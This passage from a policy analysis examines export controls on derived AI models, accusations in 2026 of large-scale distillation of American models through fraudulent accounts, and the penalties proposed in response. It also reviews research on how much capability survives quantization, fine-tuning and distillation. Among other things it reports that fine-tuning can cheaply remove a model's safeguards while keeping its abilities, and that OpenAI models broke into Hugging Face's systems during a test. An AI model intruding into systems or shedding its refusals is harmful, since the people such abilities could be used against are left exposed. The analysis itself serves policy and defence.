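For Pq, $p$ is very small, since rounding the weights is unlikely to add a dangerous ability and usually leaves most existing ones intact. For a model fine-tuned to find software vulnerabilities, $p$ may be much larger, even if the fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third rule is a poor guide in that case because it measures the compute used for a change rather than its effect.

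If the parent model is controlled, wrongly presuming that a variant should be too costs the variant's maker sales, so the maker has a reason to pay for a test that would lift the control. If the parent is just below the control threshold, wrongly presuming that the variant is too could let a dangerous variant be exported freely, and its maker has no reason to ask for a test. Regulators could therefore let makers challenge an inherited control at their own expense, but require tests when someone fine-tunes an uncontrolled model for a sensitive task such as finding vulnerabilities.

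S, T and G, by contrast, each cost about $10 million to train, so a $300,000 test would add only 3 percent to the cost. None of them contains P's weights, so there is also less reason to assume that they resemble P. Judging each model afresh is therefore most practical for students trained from scratch, while presuming that a model resembles P makes more sense for Pq and Pf.

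## Acting against extraction instead of controlling the derived model

Testing each new model helps only if officials can still stop it from spreading. If the laboratory that made S posts S's weights online, a test may show how dangerous S is, but officials can no longer contain it by refusing an export license. Some American policy researchers therefore want the government to act against the people who extract P's abilities, if possible before they finish training.

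Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that a product must pass through and that a government can close. S has at least two chokepoints, the accounts its makers used to query P and the chips they trained it on.

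Two House of Representatives committees reached a similar view in November 2026, after investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they point out that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider these derivatives far harder to trace than telecoms equipment. Their recommendations include sharing threat information and penalizing illicit extraction.

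*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the fullest case for this approach. It defines adversarial distillation as extracting a model's capabilities at scale, through unauthorized access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. Access is unauthorized if the user gets around the provider's technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls. CNAS also warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can freely distil them from that developer's model. Stopping the first extraction would therefore prevent those later models too.

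Under this definition, officials need to know how a laboratory obtained its answers and whom it works for, but they don't need to examine the finished model. If S's makers are in China and bought P's answers under false names, they are extractors. T's makers would be too, unless officials decided that their 330 billion tokens did not count as "at scale". G's makers are not extractors, because they never used P. The definition also leaves out Pq and Pf, whose makers already had P's weights, either under a licence or through ordinary theft.

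### The accusations of 2026

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* dates American suspicions to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get around its restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its models but did not say who was behind it.

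On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives the number for each company, and Just Security describes what each sought.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading another model's answers |
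| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so most of the accounts may have looked ordinary. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 of the accounts and mixed the extraction with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

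Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The three companies together are therefore alleged to have taken about as much text as T's makers took from P, and perhaps a tenth of what S's makers took. If one of them had used all of it to train a model like S from scratch, the text would have stayed below the ten percent threshold in the January 2025 rule. CNAS instead compares the amount with the whole fine-tuning dataset for DeepSeek's R1 model, which Epoch AI, a research group, put at only 6.4 billion tokens. The alleged amount is therefore very large for a final stage of training, and it includes only the campaigns that Anthropic detected.

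The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser. He described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, and promised to help companies defend themselves and hold the foreign organisations accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten any Chinese laboratory. In late June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

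The dispute became much more public in July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and released its weights on July 27 (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Between those dates, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a large-scale distillation platform and using it to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand (Stan, 2026, *White House*, The Next Web).

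Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything learned from Fable 5, and researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off worldwide after the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). His doubt deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers.

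Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's claims. CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group that favours penalties, record no reply from DeepSeek, MiniMax or the Chinese government to the February accusations. The public evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the accusers' records. Uren mentions reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on its exports of new open-weight models, which is the clearest sign of how it may react.

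### Checking customers and sharing warnings

A developer can first try to stop extraction at the customer account, by checking who is paying, where requests come from, what users ask the model to do and how use changes over time. These checks work poorly when an intermediary hides the customer's identity.

CNAS describes two main kinds of intermediary. A *token mixer* is a routing service that lets a software company reach many models through one connection. Most of its business is legitimate, but it may present its own credentials in place of the customer's and spread the requests across several providers. *Transfer stations* resell access to American models in places where the developers do not offer it. One of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so it already budgets for developers closing its accounts.

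The developers cannot see the whole campaign either. If S's makers buy a third of their answers directly from P's developer and a third through each of two cloud companies, each seller sees only a third of the traffic. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer. Companies also worry that exchanging customer information could breach antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose.

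CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share warning signs without disclosing what customers wrote. One method is to exchange *hashes*, short codes computed from each suspicious prompt. If two companies' hashes match, they know they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, so the companies would need a kind that gives similar prompts similar hashes. CNAS proposes to build the exchange on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members already share some information, and to have the National Security Agency help identify who is behind the accounts.

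Anthropic went further on its own in October 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that the company stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which could be used to draw out the model's reasoning, and added a two-stage detector for bulk extraction. It also lowered usage limits for suspected extractors and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic said these steps reduced the reasoning text that customers could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that the detector's false-positive rate was below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, a company with a million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to a thousand of them. Anthropic acknowledged the burden on legitimate users and warned that extraction would move to less protected services unless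 other companies adopted similar defences.

### What an Entity List designation would do

The Entity List names foreign organisations and people who cannot be sent items covered by American export controls without a licence. A committee drawn from several departments can add a company if the committee has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than proving in court that one model was trained on another's outputs. Developers' account records might meet it, even if nobody could show what a laboratory did with the answers it obtained from their models.

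IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the committee consider listing the laboratories, because losing accounts hurts them little compared with what they gain. Just Security names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. CNAS would list foreign resellers and routers first, and have BIS tell American developers how to recognise a listed reseller that reopens under another name.

A listing would require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. In January 2026 the administration began considering sales of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers case by case. Just Security points out that listing a laboratory would override that policy and bring back the presumption of denial.

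The list has serious gaps. BIS does not treat answers sold through an API as controlled items, so a listed laboratory might be able to buy them lawfully. Listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, shows how limited the effect of listing can be. BIS listed it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber operations. Nobody knows how good the model would have been without the listing. A company already on the list also has less to lose from an accusation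 of extraction, because the government has already imposed this penalty.

Listing Zhipu also does not stop Americans from downloading its published weights, because it restricts only what they send to the company. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the safeguards on leading American models hindered Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack. Uren recounts that Hugging Face instead ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

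### Sanctions in stages

CNAS and Just Security both want the president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets him restrict dealings with foreigners after he declares an emergency. An order could begin by barring American companies from selling computing services to named laboratories. CNAS's version would also cover a model's answers, which the Entity List does not. The strongest step is *blocking*, which freezes any property a laboratory has within American reach and forbids Americans to deal with the laboratory. Blocking also covers any company the laboratory owns at least half of, so new subsidiaries would be less useful as a way around the restrictions.

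The two plans order these steps differently. CNAS would block the intermediaries first, then limit services to the Chinese developers, and block the developers only if they continued the extraction. Just Security would list the developers, then issue the order and name the executives and engineers involved, and use full blocking last. It also calls for the government to state what would end the pressure, such as a verifiable commitment to stop extraction and dismantle the false accounts. Threatening the developers in stages gives them a reason to stop. Just Security's main concern about retaliation is that China could cut exports of rare earth minerals, which the United States has little capacity to refine.

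IAPS suggests the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 as another route. It requires the president to identify foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on them. The government first used it in February 2026. Applying it to distillation would require treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret, even though its developer sells the model's answers to customers. IAPS accepts that this reading would be new, and Just Security considers the emergency powers safer for that reason.

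### The bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would make parts of this programme routine. The State Department would regularly assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of the organisations responsible. The committee that manages the Entity List would then have to decide formally whether to add them, and the president could impose blocking sanctions. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" by how someone gained access, and aims its penalties at organisations linked to certain countries. Its main mechanism does not depend on how capable the resulting model is.

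The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.

A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act from October, concentrates on defence. It would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from open-model developers' routine sharing. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that rivals will stay six to twelve months behind and copy American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, then overtake when the American market weakens. Voluntary standards would mostly help smaller providers, since the leading developers already have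 their own defences.

### Limits on what the government buys

A government can control what it buys more easily than how foreign developers train models, because it can refuse any product whose origin the seller will not explain. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by two representatives on 1 October, would stop the whole federal government from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that proposals in the House committees' November report would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

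The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 goes furthest on derived models. Section 1651 would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies. Zhou reports that the ban would extend to *derivative models*, whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. The bill would again control models by descent, but it would apply to government purchases rather than exports. If S's maker were on the list, the Pentagon could not use S, and G would probably be barred too, because 40 percent of its training used S's answers. T and P would be unaffected unless a listed company had made them.

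Unlike an export official, a procurement office can make the seller document the model's origins as a condition of the contract, so it does not have to prove descent itself. Officials would still have to choose a threshold for "substantially", much as BIS chose ten percent.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers' own defences | In use, and stronger at Anthropic since October |
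| Entity List designation for distillation | None by mid-October |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July, with no order by mid-October |
| H.R. 8283 | Through committee in April, not law by mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed in October |
| China FIREWALL Act and section 1651 | Proposals in October |
| Ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | Ordered in October |

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in early 2025, has suggested that good company defences could make government action less urgent.

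### The objection that distillation is ordinary practice

Many AI developers train on the outputs of other companies' models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because he thinks it will link a technique that researchers everywhere need with the misconduct of a few laboratories.

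Sokhansanj argues that even mass distillation is not theft of a model. The distiller never obtains the code or weights, American law does not treat an AI system as an author, and ordinary answers are not secret because anyone with an account can get them. Many distillers break the provider's terms of service, but if every breach counted as theft, a company could turn its own contract into criminal law. American developers also trained their models on other people's work, and many writers and artists are suing them for doing so without permission.

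This is a strong argument against penalising distillation as such, and CNAS's definition mostly avoids that mistake. The argument is less persuasive when a laboratory creates thousands of false identities to regain access after a provider has banned it. Sokhansanj agrees that such conduct may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and supports information-sharing and prosecution where the facts allow. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) likewise proposes sanctions for "industrial-scale fraud" but not for distillation itself.

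The main remaining disagreement is over contractual limits. CNAS counts getting around a contractual control as unauthorized access, which might include a Chinese laboratory that gave its real name and then trained on P's answers against P's terms. Sokhansanj would leave that breach to the contract. His position seems better for penalties as severe as blocking, because P's developer can rewrite its terms at any time. Limiting such penalties to laboratories that used false credentials or evaded a ban would still cover most of the conduct that Anthropic alleged.

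### Penalties that reach every model a company makes

Another objection is that punishing a laboratory indirectly controls its models. American cloud companies host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. If the Treasury blocked such a laboratory, American companies could not pay it or sign that agreement. They might stop using all its models, including any not derived from P. The penalty could therefore be broader than a descent rule, which would not cover the laboratory's independent models.

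It could also be narrower, because anyone who had already downloaded S could keep using it, and a laboratory in another country could still train G on its answers. Supporters can reply that the penalty is meant to deter the next extraction, and that a government can lift sanctions if the laboratory stops. This argument is stronger for targeted limits on services than for full blocking. It also assumes that officials punish the right laboratory for the right conduct, which is a reason to publish more evidence than Kratsios did in July.

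### Whether chip controls would do more

Chip controls, like the November limits on rented computing power, restrict S without anyone having to prove extraction. According to IAPS, Anthropic has noted that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power. CNAS wants chip controls to continue alongside its other measures.

But extraction also weakens chip controls. Under the earlier assumptions, more than half the computation behind S, even excluding P's own training, was used to generate P's answers on machines that P's developer paid for. A laboratory that lost access to P would have to generate comparable text with a weaker model, pay people to write it, or train on less text.

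The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers early evidence on both measures. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights, in November. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule of 19 November could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

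These accounts come from anonymous sources, and the chip rule was only a week old, so its effects were still forecasts. The delay at Z.AI had already happened, which is modest evidence that company defences work without a new law. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 can match models three or four times as large.

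## How much capability survives fine-tuning, quantization and distillation

The delay at Z.AI suggests that a laboratory loses something when it can no longer collect answers from American models, but it doesn't show how much ability those answers were adding. Extending P's restrictions to a derived model makes most sense if the new model can still do what the government wanted to keep from certain recipients.

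Since 2025 researchers have measured such losses many times, mostly in open-weight models and with the same few tests. AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 questions a year. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems that are easier for today's models, and GSM8K consists of primary-school arithmetic. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions about graduate-level science. None of these tests measures skill at breaking into networks or designing pathogens, so they give only indirect evidence of whether a dangerous ability would survive.

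### Quantized copies

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits reduces its capability very little. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models of 7 to 72 billion weights on tasks with inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and tasks that required long written answers. Two 8-bit methods lowered average scores by 0.2 and 0.8 points.

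Pq uses 4 bits, and large models still lose little capability at that precision. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested full-size copies of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 with 8-bit weights that fill about 670 gigabytes. A 4-bit copy filled 377 gigabytes, and its weighted average score over nine tests fell from 85.8 to 85.2.

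Quantization harms small models more, especially on hard problems. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, including the simple rounding that produced Pq. The table gives some of the AIME scores from these two studies.

| Model | Total weights | Bits and method | Original | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 4, standard | 77.5 | 75.4 |
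| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2, standard | 38.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 4, simple rounding | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 3, AWQ | 86.7 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4, simple rounding | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4, AWQ | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 3, AWQ | 76.7 | 20.0 |

AWQ, a quantization method that uses sample text to choose its scales, didn't really improve Qwen3-4B's AIME score at 4 bits, since one question is worth 3.3 points. At 3 bits, the model lost 56.7 points on AIME but an average of only 3.3 across three general tests, so an official who checked only the general tests would have missed nearly all of the damage.

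Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, also found that reasoning models lost about one point with 4-bit weights under the best method, and that 3-bit weights were risky. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost at least 10 points at 3 bits. But in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small reasoning model did so much worse on three tests at 4 bits that the researchers used only 8 bits for the rest of their work.

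Even a large model can lose one ability almost completely. Mekala and colleagues report that, with a widely used 4-bit format, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on finding facts in long texts in many languages, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. But a licensing official shouldn't count on such failures, because anyone who holds P can make another copy with a better method. For example, a 2-bit version of R1 that kept extra bits for its more sensitive layers lost under 1 percent of its average score.

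The holder of P can also retrain a quantized copy to recover lost accuracy. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, reports that briefly training 4-bit models to match their originals' probabilities restored nearly all of their accuracy. NVIDIA stands to gain from this result because it sells chips that run this 4-bit format. Huawei and China Unicom, whose researchers produced two of the other studies, also gain from cheaper ways to run models. Still, the losses that Mekala and colleagues found on long inputs varied too much between models to suggest that quantization reliably removes an ability.

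Some quantized models also write more reasoning text before they answer. Lian and colleagues found increases of 4 to 43 percent in 4-bit copies of Qwen3-30B, depending on the quantization method. The extra text makes a copy slower to use, but a recipient looking for software flaws can probably tolerate the delay.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior using very little computation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek turned ordinary open models into reasoning models by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts that dataset at around 4 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion that CNAS cites. By the $6ND$ formula, training a model with 32 billion weights on two or three passes through 4 billion tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Pf's maker used fifty times as much computation, although P is a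 much larger model.

A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's ability. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on 7,500 problems. Its accuracy on 500 other problems rose from 62.6 to 74.8 percent. The gains came mostly on problems that the original already solved fairly often. The fine-tuned model never solved about a sixth of the problems that the original had solved only one to four times in 256 attempts. Pf would probably also do better than P in the area of its new training and a little worse on some of the hardest problems.

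A model can also lose its safeguards while keeping its abilities. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reviews evidence that removing safeguards takes negligible computation. Gomes concludes that restricting open weights is misdirected, because developers also let customers fine-tune some closed models. If a model is already controlled, however, the evidence supports controlling its fine-tuned versions too, since a small change may leave a recipient with all of P's dangerous abilities and none of its refusals.

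### Students trained by the teacher's own developer

DeepSeek's 2025 models are still the best-known example of distillation. The company owned the teacher model, R1, but the student models began as open models from Alibaba and Meta. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The table compares those 37 billion weights with the sizes of four students built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

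| Model | Weights used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500, but it kept only 36 percent on AIME. On GPQA it kept 19 percent, after subtracting from both scores the 25 points expected from guessing among four options. The largest student kept 80 percent by the same measure.

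DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight base model by reinforcement learning instead of on R1's examples. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, well below the distilled version. DeepSeek reported these figures itself. A better reinforcement learning recipe might have narrowed the gap.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) makes a closer comparison, testing two training methods on the same model. The model had 8 billion weights, had already learned from a larger model's written answers, and scored 55.0 on AIME. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while learning from the larger model's token probabilities raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 and took 1,800 GPU-hours. A teacher model can correct every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for a whole attempt. Training with teachers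 in this way has since spread to large models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers.

Students trained this way may resemble their teachers across a fairly broad range of abilities. Epoch AI reports that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although OpenAI's small models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. If P's developer distilled a student not much smaller than P, officials would have good grounds for presuming that it kept most of P's abilities. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller could keep the same broad range, so officials would have poor grounds for presuming the same of it.

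### Students trained on another company's answers

Outsiders usually get a model's text without probabilities. DeepSeek also trained its distilled models on text alone. (Epoch AI describes these models as learning from full probabilities, but DeepSeek reports ordinary fine-tuning on written samples.) Distilling from bought text can therefore work too, but the results vary much more.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment close to what American companies fear. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are all commercial models. A control version learned from questions and final answers alone.

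| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Worked answers from a commercial model | 51.8 to 54.8 | 12.1 to 16.3 |

The gain is very large on primary-school arithmetic but small on competition mathematics, the harder set from which MATH-500 is drawn. A model that scores under 1 percent on GSM8K probably needs to learn to write out its steps more than it needs to learn arithmetic. The control data had no steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain depended on a commercial teacher model or whether any worked solutions, including ones written by people, would have produced it.

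Training on a small amount of teacher data sometimes improves a student model very little. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), training on 1,000 answers from a much larger model raised a student's GSM8K score only from 67.3 to 68.7. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on checked records of a 27-billion-weight model's programming work. The student solved 23 of 46 tasks on average, against 20 for its base model, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers attribute the result partly to the small dataset and shortened records, so it doesn't rule out gains from a larger campaign.

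A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student either. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) trained students from scratch, as S's makers did, and compared each with a matching control that had no teacher. With a standard architecture, the strongest teachers produced worse students than some weaker teachers did. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy. The student of the teacher that had learned to give shorter explanations scored two points lower, probably because a small model could not follow such compressed reasoning.

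Nobody has run the comparison that would settle the public dispute over how much Chinese models gain from training on American models' answers. According to CNAS, this would require training a Chinese laboratory's model twice, with and without those answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and would need data that the laboratory keeps secret. CNAS instead reasons that well-run companies would not have mounted such large campaigns if they gained nothing. That inference is reasonable but limited, because a company may buy data that is cheap and might help. CNAS also observes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, but acknowledges that their developers may have concentrated on those subjects.

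CNAS and IAPS both make proposals that give them a reason to believe that extraction works. IAPS still concedes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training and do not always help, and this concession carries more weight because it weakens the case for IAPS's own proposals.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Laboratories rarely stop training a student model once it has learned from a teacher model's answers. DeepSeek did stop there with its 2025 student models, and said that adding reinforcement learning could have improved them substantially. As a student improves through its own trial and error, a smaller share of its ability comes from the teacher.

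Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that laboratories use a stronger model's answers mainly to start fine-tuning, especially in an unfamiliar subject, and then do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning themselves. He says distillation has become less important to the final result as that later work has grown. He also reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Lambert works on open models, so he isn't neutral either, but the experiments with stronger teachers support his last point.

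A teacher can still have a lasting effect, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to work with. In the method that Kim and colleagues studied, a model might try each problem eight times, and a problem on which every attempt fails has no effect on training. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

When $p$ is 1 percent, the model has about an 8 percent chance of learning anything from the problem in that round. If training on a teacher's answers first raises $p$ to 20 percent, the chance rises to 83 percent. A short stage of distillation could therefore make much of the later training possible while using very little of the computation.

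Distillation may also add knowledge that reinforcement learning would not have supplied. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student with its base model over many attempts at each problem. The student could solve problems that the base model could not, whereas reinforcement learning alone mostly made the base model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Kim and colleagues then trained a student only on answers to problems its base model could sometimes solve. The student became more accurate, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow. They conclude that a teacher extends that range only when it passes on new knowledge.

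An export official would care about this difference. A student model that only becomes more reliable at familiar tasks has gained less from P than one that acquires specialist knowledge, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities, even though the share of training operations spent on P's text is the same in both cases.

### Copying style and gaining ability

Several studies suggest that student models learn their teachers' style more readily than their underlying skill. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a small number of teacher examples improved a model more than reinforcement learning alone. The student began to use the teacher's connecting phrases and human-sounding asides, and more often tried several approaches to a problem.

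*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) looked at whether models write more on problems that take people longer, as they would if they adjusted their effort to difficulty. Distilled students followed this pattern less closely than their own base models. They had learned to write out long reasoning, but apparently not when a problem needs it.

Imitating a teacher's style can make a student model more capable. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) summarises work by Lippmann and Yang, who found that style accounts for much of a student model's large improvement in reasoning. Checking a result or trying another approach is partly a habit of writing, and a model that acquires the habit solves more problems. A government worried about what a student model can do has no reason to care whether the model understands its own working.

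The finding is a bigger problem for a rule based on ancestry. If S mostly learned how to set out its reasoning, it could have learned the same thing from many other models, including free ones. The fact that its makers used P would then be a poor reason to treat S as having P's controlled abilities. It would be a much better reason if P supplied answers that no open model could have given.

A high score on one test is also weak evidence that a student model has copied its teacher's abilities in general. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher on the main measure while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. Distillation can change behaviour too. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models gave stereotyped answers to 10.5 percent of ordinary prompts, against 4.9 percent for the comparison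 models, and did worse on questions of ethics. P's safety record would therefore be a poor guide to how S behaves.

### How much of the cost a teacher saves

The largest published savings concern a single stage of training. Alibaba's comparison implies that a teacher cut the cost of one stage by 90 percent. If a stage accounts for a share $f$ of the whole cost and a teacher makes it $k$ times cheaper, the overall saving is

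$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With $k = 10$, using the teacher saves 9 percent of the total cost if the stage accounts for a tenth of it, and 45 percent if the stage accounts for half. Neither figure includes the cost of training the teacher.

By DeepSeek's account, turning its base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at its assumed rental price. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 of those hours. At the processing rate assumed earlier, fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight student would add roughly 1,300 hours. Someone who already had R1 and a finished base model could therefore get most of R1's measured reasoning ability for about 4 percent of that $294,000. This estimate excludes the cost of the base model, which is far higher.

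The best independent estimate for a model's overall abilities comes from Epoch AI, which tentatively concludes that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but probably not ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model trained partly through distillation, which beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats that result as an upper limit because other improvements also helped. It also warns that its examples measure different things, some counting data and others model size. Congressman Harrigan fears that rivals can copy American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. That would be a tenfold to twentyfold saving, which is more than this evidence supports for broad ability.

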